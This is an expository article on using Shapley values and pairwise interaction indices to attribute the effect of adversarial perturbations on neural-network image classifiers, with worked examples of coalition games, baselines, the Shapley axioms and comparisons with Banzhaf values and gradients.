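# Shapley values and pairwise interactions of input perturbations in neural networks

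## Background: classifiers, input perturbations and coalition games

The Shapley value and the Shapley interaction index are two measures from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together. Machine learning researchers use them to analyse the effect of changing a neural network's input in many places at once. The Shapley value assigns each changed place a share of the total effect on the output. The interaction index measures how much larger or smaller the joint effect of two changes is than the sum of their separate effects. Much of this work concerns image classifiers and adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people can barely see but that cause the network to misclassify it.

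### From an input to a class

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel) and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class's logit. A logit can be any real number, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

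The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to one and keep the order of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits count.

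A loss measures how bad a classifier's answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over a large set of labelled examples.

Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a cat, and then receives the same photograph after a small change (the numbers are invented):

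| Class | Logit, original | Probability, original | Logit, changed | Probability, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.705 | 1.2 | 0.320 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.259 | 1.9 | 0.644 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 0.035 | −1.0 | 0.035 |

The loss rises from 0.35 to 1.14, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. The logit margin, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, goes from −1.0 to +0.7. A positive margin means the prediction is wrong.

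### Perturbing the input

An input perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, which gives the perturbed input x + δ. Some perturbations are large and obvious, such as painting over the cat's ear and watching the cat logit to find out whether the network's answer depends on the ear. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how the explanation method LIME divides an image into patches called superpixels and replaces some of them with an average of the neighbouring pixels to represent missing patches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average over the data and a blurred copy of the image among the common replacements. In every case, δ is the replacement minus the original in the places covered, and zero everywhere else.

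An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input meant to produce a wrong answer while staying too small for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named inputs changed in this way "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a wrongly classified copy hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled each altered photograph an ostrich.

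There are two common measures of a perturbation's size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input.

The two measures can give quite different impressions. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers who attack CIFAR-10 classifiers often set an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which lets every number change by up to about 3% of its range. The L2 size is at most the L-infinity size times the square root of the number of entries, an inequality that *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to move from one measure to the other. Here that maximum is about 1.74, whereas changing a single number can give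 an L2 size of at most 1. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without both the measure and the limit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its definition of an adversarial example.

A small adversarial perturbation can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on the MNIST handwritten digits. The adversarial perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced accuracy to 0% on the networks they were made for. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

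Part of the reason, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, is that when a model relies on many weak features, a perturbation within an L-infinity limit can push all of them in the harmful direction at once. Suppose a classifier's score is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Moving one number by 8/255 shifts the score by less than 0.002, but moving all of them by that much, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by about 4.8. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total usually stays within 0.2 of zero.

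In a weighted sum, each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. In a deep network, however, changing one part of an image can alter the effect of changing another, so the effects of changing each pixel alone may add up to something very different from the effect of the whole perturbation.

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases. A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at the original input, and changes the whole input accordingly. A multi-step attack makes a smaller change, computes the gradient again at the perturbed input, and repeats, so its later changes depend on its earlier ones.

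The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST and got a small network's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights.

Adversarial training reduces the problem but has not removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. One standard network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. One of the most robust networks in their comparison reached 71.07%. That figure is an upper bound, because nobody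 can test every perturbation and a stronger attack might fool the network on more images.

A perturbation transfers if it was made for one network but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues observed this between networks with different numbers of layers, and between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

### Coalition games

Dividing credit for a joint effect among many changes closely resembles a problem in economics. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out the basic model. It has a finite set N of players, and any group of them is a coalition. Each coalition S has a worth, v(S), a single number for what its members can obtain together. The theory takes these worths as given, leaving aside how the members achieve them, and studies how to divide the worth of the full set, v(N), among the players.

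Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example in which each player owns one glove, either a left or a right. A matching pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose there is one player of each kind. Paying each player what he can earn alone gives both nothing and leaves the dollar unallocated. If each is instead paid what the group would lose without him, they get $1 each, which is more in total than the pair sells for. The players' positions are identical, so an even split is the obvious answer.

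If a second owner of a left glove joins, the total is still $1. Removing either left glove alone doesn't reduce this total, so the second measure gives both left-glove owners zero, even though a pair requires one of their gloves. Shapley's solution pays the owner of the right glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each.

Hiding one input at a time can also make relevant inputs look irrelevant. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1. The answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so neither value appears to contribute to it. An image classifier could behave similarly if either of a cat's ears were enough for it to recognize the cat. Covering one ear at a time would leave the cat logit unchanged, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that ears don't matter.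 Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to consider every subset of the values, including those where several are hidden at once.

A player's size is also an unreliable guide to its power. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 48 seats each and four parties hold one seat each. Shapley's solution gives each large party 0.3 of the power and each small party 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because the large parties compete for the small parties' votes. For a similar reason, a pixel that changes very little might contribute a lot to a successful attack.

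Lloyd Shapley posed and solved the general problem in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He stated three axioms and proved that only one division satisfies them all. This division gives each player the average amount they add by joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea much later. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the feature values of a single input as the players, and the difference they make to the prediction as the amount to be divided. In their example of a Titanic passenger, the features are sex, age and class of travel. Lundberg and Lee then generalized the approach and named it SHAP. They showed that six existing explanation methods represent a prediction as a sum with one term for each feature, and that within this family only the Shapley values satisfy three desirable properties.

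Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, applied the same tool to adversarial perturbations. In their game, the players are the separate parts of the perturbation, and they divide the change that the whole perturbation makes to the scores before the softmax. The researcher chooses how to construct the game, and different constructions give different answers. Sarpong and Commey argue in their survey that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that its results have meaning only relative to those assumptions.

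### Two questions about a perturbation

Consider again the photograph of a cat that a small change turned into a "dog". Suppose the change covers two regions, the ear and the carpet, and that someone applies it to each region separately:

| Regions perturbed | Logit margin |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Ear only | −0.8 |
| Carpet only | −0.7 |
| Ear and carpet | +0.7 |

The full perturbation raises the margin by 1.7. Changing the ear alone raises it by 0.2 and changing the carpet alone raises it by 0.3, which leaves 1.2 unaccounted for. The Shapley value measures how much each changed part contributed by dividing the full 1.7 among the parts, including this remaining 1.2.

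The extra 1.2 appears only when both regions change, and neither region alone is enough to make the network wrong. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* describes such a pair of players as complementary, with a positive interaction. If two players obtain less together than the sum of what they obtain separately, like the two values in "1 OR 1", they are redundant and the interaction is negative. If the joint result equals the sum, the two players seem to act independently.

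This comparison is enough when there are only two regions. A real perturbation may have thousands of parts. Changes to the ear and the carpet could reinforce each other while the rest of the picture is intact, but duplicate each other once the whiskers have changed too. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore require a measure of interaction to account for what the two players add, separately and together, to every coalition they might join.

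## Defining the game: players, presence, absence and worth

To work out what a changed region adds to every group of other changed regions, an experimenter needs a number for each group. The full list of these numbers is the coalition game. Wang and colleagues construct it for an adversarial perturbation as follows:

1. Fix the input x and the perturbation δ. The attack that produced δ has already finished, and δ stays the same from here on.
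2. Divide δ into n perturbation units. The set of all units is N.
3. For a coalition S, which can be any set of units, make a partial perturbation δ^(S). It equals δ on the units in S and zero on all the others.
4. Run the network on x + δ^(S).
5. Read one number from the output. This number is the worth, v(S).

The empty coalition leaves the input as it was, so v(∅) describes the network's response to the original photograph. The full coalition applies the whole perturbation, so v(N) describes its response to x + δ. The difference, v(N) − v(∅), is the total effect to be divided among the units. All the other coalitions produce mixed inputs, with some units perturbed and the rest at their original values. There are 2^n coalitions of n units, so there are 2^n − 2 mixed inputs.

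The worth of the cat's ear alone is the effect of the ear's part of this particular δ, because the attack is not rerun for smaller coalitions. That part may be a poor attack when the rest is missing. An attacker who could change only the ear would probably change it differently.

### Choosing the units

The smallest unit is a single number in the input, such as the red value of one pixel. Wang and colleagues define their game at this level, where a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels would have 150,528 players. Estimating interactions repeatedly during an attack then took too much computation, so they divided the image into a 16 × 16 grid instead. This reduces the number of players to 256, each a square of 14 × 14 pixels in a picture of this size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, use the same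 grid in their experiments. Even 256 players can form about 10^77 coalitions, far too many to run.

Image units can be superpixels instead of squares. Superpixels follow the outlines of things in the picture, so a whole ear can be one player. In text, each word can be a player. Language networks convert a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the perturbation on a replaced word is the new embedding minus the old one. Inserted words are harder to treat as players, because removing one moves every word after it.

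Grouping pixels into regions doesn't change the worth of any coalition that remains in the coarser game, because switching on the ear region gives the same input as switching on all its pixels. But the coarser game leaves out every run in which only part of the ear has changed. If two pixels in the ear have an effect only when both change, the coarser game attributes that effect to the ear as a whole and doesn't show that it came from a combination of pixels.

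The placement of the grid matters because perturbed pixels may well work in groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of them could form an edge, a pattern that might stop working if a few of its pixels were missing. An edge inside one region is credited to that region, but if a grid line cuts the edge in two, the same effect can appear as an interaction between neighbouring regions. Moving the grid by a few pixels could make this interaction vanish while the network, the picture and the perturbation stay the same. A reported interaction between regions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the grid lines fall.

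### Choosing the worth

The network returns one logit per class, and the game needs a single number. Three papers on adversarial perturbations reduce the logits to a number in three different ways. The table applies all three to the photograph of the cat, with invented logits that match the margins given earlier:

| Regions perturbed | Cat, dog and truck logits | Logit margin | Increase in loss | Truck logit minus cat logit |
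|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Ear only | 1.9, 1.1, −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.06 | −2.9 |
| Carpet only | 1.8, 1.1, −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.09 | −2.8 |
| Ear and carpet | 1.2, 1.9, −1.0 | +0.7 | 0.79 | −2.2 |

Wang and colleagues use the logit margin, whose sign is enough to tell whether an attack that only aims for a wrong answer has succeeded. The wrong class in the margin is always the dog in the table, but with a real network it could be the dog for one coalition and the truck for another.

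Zhang and colleagues define a coalition's worth as the increase in classification loss, which their attacks are designed to maximize. They subtract the loss on the original input, so the empty coalition is worth zero, as the standard theory requires. In the margin game the empty coalition is worth −1.0, but this does not affect the players' shares, because adding the same constant to every worth leaves the differences between coalitions unchanged.

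It is harder to tell from the loss whether the attack has succeeded. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, means the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With C classes, a loss above ln C means the true class has less than an equal share, so another class has more and the prediction is wrong. Between those two values, the prediction could be right or wrong. The loss of 1.14 for the fully perturbed photograph is just above ln 3, about 1.10.

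A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. For such attacks, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines the worth as the target class's score minus the true class's score, both taken before the softmax. If the target is "truck", the perturbation raises the worth by 0.8, entirely because the cat logit falls. The truck logit does not change, and the network never comes close to predicting "truck". If the target is "dog", the worths equal the logit margins, because dog is the highest-scoring wrong class in all four runs. The paper also defines a game whose worth is the size of the perturbation needed when the attack may change only the regions in S, so each coalition requires a new attack.

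The choice also affects how much the two regions seem to depend on each other. In the same four runs, the extra effect of changing both regions together is 71% of the total when measured on the logit margin and 81% when measured on the loss.

### Masking as a perturbation

Most uses of the Shapley value in machine learning instead aim to identify which parts of an unaltered picture led the network to classify it as a cat. The players are then parts of the picture, and an absent player is a part withheld from the network.

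Removing an input is difficult because, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*, most models need all their inputs to make a prediction. An experimenter therefore has to replace the missing input with something. They compare 26 explanation methods, with replacement values ranging from zeros to the output of a generative model. Some methods avoid the problem by training a separate model for every subset of the features, which requires up to 2^n models for n features.

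The simplest filling comes from one fixed alternative input, called the baseline, such as a completely black image. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. Let x′ be the baseline and f(x) the number read from the network. The worth of a coalition in this game is

w(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}),

which means that the features in S keep their original values and all the others take their values from the baseline.

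Masking of this kind is a special case of perturbation, with δ = x′ − x. Switching on a unit replaces its original value with the baseline value, so the worth of S in the perturbation game is

v(S) = f(x′_S; x_{N∖S}) = w(N∖S).

The explanation game and the perturbation game consist of the same 2^n runs but define presence in opposite ways. A player is present in the explanation game when it keeps its original value, and in the perturbation game when it is masked.

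The reversal changes the sign of every importance score. If restoring the ear raises the cat logit by some amount, then masking the ear in the same surroundings lowers it by that amount. The interaction between two units keeps its sign, because the two sign changes, one from each unit, cancel out.

In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). In the explanation game, the full coalition is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, so each feature's Shapley value is ½. In the perturbation game, δ is (−1, −1), the empty coalition is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, so each unit's Shapley value is −½. The extra effect of having both players, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), is 1 in both games (1 − 0 − 0 + 0 in the first and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 in the second).

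An adversarial perturbation game is Baseline Shapley with the perturbed image as the input to explain and the original image as the baseline, so results about Baseline Shapley also apply to it. For instance, Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature's zero point and units do not affect the attributions. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would leave every attribution the same, provided the model was adjusted to match.

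The choice of baseline can greatly change the attributions. When Sarpong and Commey change the baseline in their example from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because it is the only one that differs from the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against using zeros by default, since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In a photograph, zero is black, and black pixels may be evidence the network uses to recognize a black cat.

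Sundararajan and Najmi see some use in this freedom to choose the baseline. If a bank has refused someone a loan, choosing a baseline with the applicant's own age could limit the explanation to what the applicant can change. Age then gets no credit, however much the model depends on it, because it is the same in the input and the baseline. A region that an attack does not change gets no credit for the same reason.

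### Averaging over many replacements

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, averages the model's output over many possible values for the missing features instead of depending on a single baseline. One common version, KernelSHAP, takes these values from other inputs in a dataset, regardless of the values of the present features.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) define a single-reference game, in which one reference input supplies all the missing values, and prove that KernelSHAP attributions are the average of the Shapley values from many such games. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) derives the same result and adds that using the average of the reference inputs as a single baseline is equivalent only for linear models. Filling a region with its average colour is therefore not equivalent to computing SHAP values in a deep network.

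An average attribution can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of the day gets an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it has the largest attribution of any feature, in absolute value, in over 60% of the single-reference games. It raises the prediction compared with some reference hours and lowers it compared with others, and these effects mostly cancel.

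SHAP's original definition draws the missing values only from inputs that agree with the features still present. This conditional version keeps the filled-in inputs more realistic, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly demonstrate this with an imaginary hiring model for a removal company. The model recommends every man and no women, and takes no account of who can lift heavy things. In the company's data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the model's score is 1, compared with an average of 0.9. Here is how three methods divide the difference from their own average score:

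| Source of the missing values | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that agree on the known features (SHAP as defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The whole dataset (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| All possible values, equally likely (IME) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a score of 1. The conditional version gives the feature credit for this information, even though changing the feature would never change the model's output.

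The conditional version can fail on continuous data. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose feature values each appear only once in the dataset. Once any one feature is known, the only matching input is the original, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Smoothing the data helps, but they find no clear rule for how much to smooth.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another common approach, which generates the missing values from a causal model of the data. For the pixels of a photograph, it's not obvious where such a model would come from.

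### What the perturbation game gains

A perturbation game avoids the question of missing data because the experimenter doesn't have to invent a value for either state of a unit. The network receives the value from the original photograph when the unit is off and the value the attack put there when it is on.

The reference input also depends on the question, and Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references accordingly. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the pool. If someone asks why the network's answer changed from "cat" to "dog", the reference is the original photograph.

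Masking is easier to misread. Painting the ear grey removes the ear and adds a grey patch, and either change could lower the cat logit. A perturbation game with that paint as δ correctly measures the paint's effect, but concluding that the network relies on the ear also requires an argument that the grey patch had no effect of its own.

However, the perturbation game is narrower in scope, because it divides the change in the network's answer among the perturbations and does not directly explain why the network recognized the cat.

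### Mixed inputs and other limits

The mixed inputs remain a problem because a network learns from whole photographs, and a picture with an adversarial pattern in 100 of its 256 regions is unlike any of them. The pattern stops abruptly at the border of each of those regions, creating a feature found in neither the original nor the fully perturbed image. Sarpong and Commey's example is a simpler case of the same problem. If the two numbers are always equal in the data, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet the Shapley value depends on the model's output for both.

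Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, consider this a reason to reject such attributions. They define an explanation as valid only if the data distribution supports it, and inputs that combine values from two sources don't come from that distribution. They accept that methods using these inputs serve another aim, understanding the model over its entire input space, but they think this aim has few practical applications.

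Adversarial attacks are a fairly clear exception. An attacker looks for any input that the network handles badly, and an analysis confined to ordinary photographs would exclude the fully perturbed image as well as the partially perturbed ones. This justifies studying the full perturbation, but it doesn't show that the network's responses to partial perturbations, which no attacker may ever use, are a good guide to how the full one works.

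Each number in a mixed input is either x_i or x_i + δ_i, so a mixed input is no further from the original than the full attack is. If the full perturbation stays within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so does every partial one, and leaving out changes can't increase the L2 norm either. With perturbations this small, all the mixed images would look like the same photograph to a person. This is only limited reassurance, because networks can respond strongly to changes of this size.

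Larger perturbations can produce coalitions that are unnatural inputs. If "She is" changes to "They are" and each word is a unit, two of the four coalitions are "They is" and "She are". A language network may respond more to the bad grammar than to the meaning of either word. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about images, where Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients, which changes all the features together in small steps and adds up the effects. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are darker versions of the whole photograph, which look more natural than images with some patches blacked out. The two methods can give different answers. Take f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, start at (0, 0) and apply the perturbation (5, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 216. The larger unit adds 125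 if it is switched on first and 215 if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170, and the smaller unit gets 46. Integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36, in proportion to their sizes. Sundararajan and Najmi find the second split somewhat more principled for this function. A drawback for perturbation games is that the gradual path never has one unit on while another is fully off, so integrated gradients doesn't directly measure what one unit does without the other.

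Finally, every result applies to one perturbation. A different attack on the same photograph, or the same attack with a different size limit, may produce different values of δ in the same regions, and so a different game. A low score for the whiskers might mean that the network relies little on them, or that this attack barely changed them.

### Games with other players

Researchers also apply the Shapley value to parts of the network. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, treat neurons, filters and larger components as players, and remove a player by disabling it. In one of their games, the players are the 256 components, called experts, of the language model Mixtral 8×7B. Disabling a single expert reduced the model's average accuracy on their tasks by 16%, from 87.8%. In this game the network changes from one coalition to the next, rather than the input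 as in a perturbation game.

The players can also be training examples, in which case the worth of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on those examples alone. A high Shapley value then means that an example helped the model learn. It does not show which part of a particular photograph, or of an attack on it, led to the model's answer.

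## The importance of one perturbed unit: the Shapley value

Suppose an attack changes three regions of a photograph, A, B and C. An experimenter runs the network on all eight combinations and records the logit margin each time (the numbers are invented):

| Units switched on | Logit margin |
|---|---|
| None | −4 |
| A | −3 |
| B | −3 |
| C | −2 |
| A and B | +1 |
| A and C | −1 |
| B and C | −1 |
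| A, B and C | +2 |

The full perturbation raises the margin by 6, from −4 to +2. The network gives a wrong answer only when A and B are both on.

The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S that doesn't contain it is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Unit A adds 1 to the worth of the original photograph, 4 if B is already on, 1 if C is already on, and 3 if both are. The jump from 1 to 4 comes from an interaction between A and B, which is measured separately. A score for A alone has to combine these four numbers, and the Shapley value is one way to average them.

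### Averaging over orders of arrival

Start from the original photograph and switch the units on one at a time. With three units there are six possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 13/6 | 13/6 | 5/3 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Every order starts at −4 and ends at +2, so each row adds up to 6, and so do the averages.

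The general formula groups together the orders in which the same units come before i:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

There are |S|! ways to order the units that come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those that come after it. Dividing the product of these two counts by n!, the number of orders of all the units, gives the probability that exactly the units in S precede i in a random order. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 each for joining B or C alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

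In a random order, unit i is equally likely to be in any position. We can therefore compute its Shapley value by averaging its marginal contributions separately for each coalition size, then taking the plain average of the results. For A, the averages are 1, 2.5 and 3, which again gives 13/6.

A real attack changes all the regions at once, so the orders don't describe how it happens. In his 1967 paper, Shapley uses a random order because that form of the definition is convenient for calculation.

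### The four properties

Efficiency means that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a perturbation, this sum is the whole change in the network's output.

Symmetry means that two units get the same score if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. A and B meet this condition, so they must get equal scores, even if their regions differ in size or in how strongly the attack changed them.

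Linearity means that if the worth is the sum of two numbers, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for those two numbers. In a targeted attack from "cat" to "dog", the worth is the dog logit minus the cat logit. A region's score can therefore be computed as its score for the dog logit minus its score for the cat logit. This doesn't work for the loss, because the loss is not a weighted sum of the logits.

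The dummy property concerns a unit that adds the same amount to every coalition. Its score is that amount. In symbols, if

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v({i}) − v(∅)

for every coalition S without i, then φ_i = v({i}) − v(∅). A region that raises the margin by 1 whatever else has changed gets a score of 1, and a region that never affects the margin gets zero.

Some papers give the condition as v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}). This is correct for Fujimoto and colleagues, who define v(∅) = 0 for every game, and it would also be correct for Zhang and colleagues' game, where the worth is the increase in loss. But Wang and colleagues print it in the appendix to a paper that uses the logit margin, for which v(∅) is normally not zero. If S is empty, their condition becomes v({i}) = v(∅) + v({i}), which is impossible unless v(∅) = 0. Suppose two units each always add 1 to a margin that starts at −4. Each alone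 gives a margin of −3, so the misprinted condition gives −6 for the pair, when the true margin is −2. The mistake doesn't affect their Shapley values, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between worths.

### Why the properties determine the value

The proof that only one rule has all four properties breaks a game into simpler games, one for each non-empty set of units T. In the game for T, a coalition is worth d(T) if it contains every unit in T, and zero otherwise. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, calls games of this form primitive games. The number d(T) is the dividend of T, the part of the worth that appears only when every unit in T is present.

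To find the dividends, start with the single units and work up. The dividend of a set is its total effect minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. A and B together raise the margin by 5, and each raises it by 1 alone, so their joint dividend is 3. The full list is:

| Set T | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend d(T) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

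The properties fully determine the scores in a primitive game. Units outside T never add anything, so they get zero by the dummy property. Units inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and efficiency makes those scores add up to d(T). By linearity, a unit's score in the original game is the sum of its scores in the primitive ones. A gets 1 from its own dividend, half of 3 from the pair and a third of −1 from the set of three, which makes 13/6. C gets 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. The starting margin of −4 does not affect any score.

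Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, shows how each property narrows the choice of scoring rule. According to *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, which summarizes the results, if a rule satisfies linearity, the dummy property and positivity, each unit's score must be a weighted average of its marginal contributions. Positivity rules out negative scores in games where adding a unit never lowers the worth. If the scores also don't depend on how the units are labelled, the weights can depend only on coalition size. These rules are called semivalues, and the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

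### Other ways to score a unit

The simplest alternatives use a single marginal contribution. One is the effect of switching a unit on first, with no others on. Another is the effect of switching it on last, which is also what the margin loses if the experimenter removes that unit from the full perturbation. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue that averages a unit's marginal contributions to all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other units with equal weights. On the three-unit game, the four measures give:

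| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Switched on last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 |

C ranks first when units act alone and last when the others are already on, and each ranking is useful for a different decision. An attacker who can change only one region should choose C, which brings the margin closest to zero. A defender who can restore only one region of the attacked photograph should choose A or B, because restoring either lowers the margin to −1 and corrects the prediction. Restoring C would leave the margin at +1. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so it isn't the best guide to either decision.

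The Banzhaf and Shapley values are close here, but their weights differ greatly when there are many units. With 256 units, the Shapley value gives every coalition size from 0 to 255 the same total weight. Most coalitions are close to half the full size, so the Banzhaf value puts about 95% of its weight on those with 112 to 143 other units. It gives almost no weight to a region's effect when it is on alone or when nearly all the others are on.

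The gradient of the margin at x differs from all four measures because it captures only the effect of very small changes. Multiplying the gradient elementwise by the perturbation and summing over a region estimates the effect of perturbing that region alone, but even this estimate can be poor. For example, if applying a fraction t of a region's perturbation raises the margin by t², the full perturbation raises it by 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope of t² is zero at the original image, where t = 0.

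In the supplement to their 2021 paper on attributions, Wang and colleagues criticize such gradient methods as biased towards one context, and argue that the Shapley value is objective because it considers all contexts. But the Banzhaf value also considers all contexts and gives different scores because it weights them differently, so the Shapley value still depends on a choice of weights.

### Units that can replace each other

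If either of two changes is enough to fool a network, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. This is better than removing one unit at a time, which would give both zero, but it can still make a group of units look unimportant.

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer if the ear and at least one of eight carpet patches change. Let a coalition have value 1 if it fools the network and 0 otherwise. This has the same structure as Shapley's glove market with one right glove and eight left ones, for which his table gives 0.889 to the right glove and 0.014 to each left one. The eight carpet patches together get only 0.111. Restoring all of them would defeat the attack just as surely as restoring the ear, so these scores might mislead a reader into thinking that the carpet hardly matters.

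The scores are correct as averages, since the ear adds something in every order where at least one patch comes before it, whereas a patch adds something only when it comes immediately after the ear and before all the other patches. But a group of units can be important even if each unit in it has a low score. An experimenter can check for this by treating the whole carpet as one unit, in which case the ear and the carpet get ½ each, but this requires knowing which units to group.

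*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds the same dependence on grouping in explanations of ordinary predictions. It considers a model with features A and B, then adds a third feature that always equals B. With two players, A's score gives equal weight to what A adds when it comes first and what it adds after B. Counting the duplicate as a third player changes these weights to one third and two thirds. If B is a sensitive characteristic and the duplicate is a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different scores.

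Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values as a possible remedy. These average only over selected orders, such as those where causes come before their effects. A duplicate that is merely an effect of B then gets no credit. The regions of an adversarial perturbation rarely have a causal order, because the attack sets all of their changes.

### Whether an average measures importance

Kumar and colleagues also object that averaging can hide how the output depends on each input. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. If there are two inputs, 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5, even though raising the first input by one adds 1 to the output and raising the second by one adds 10.

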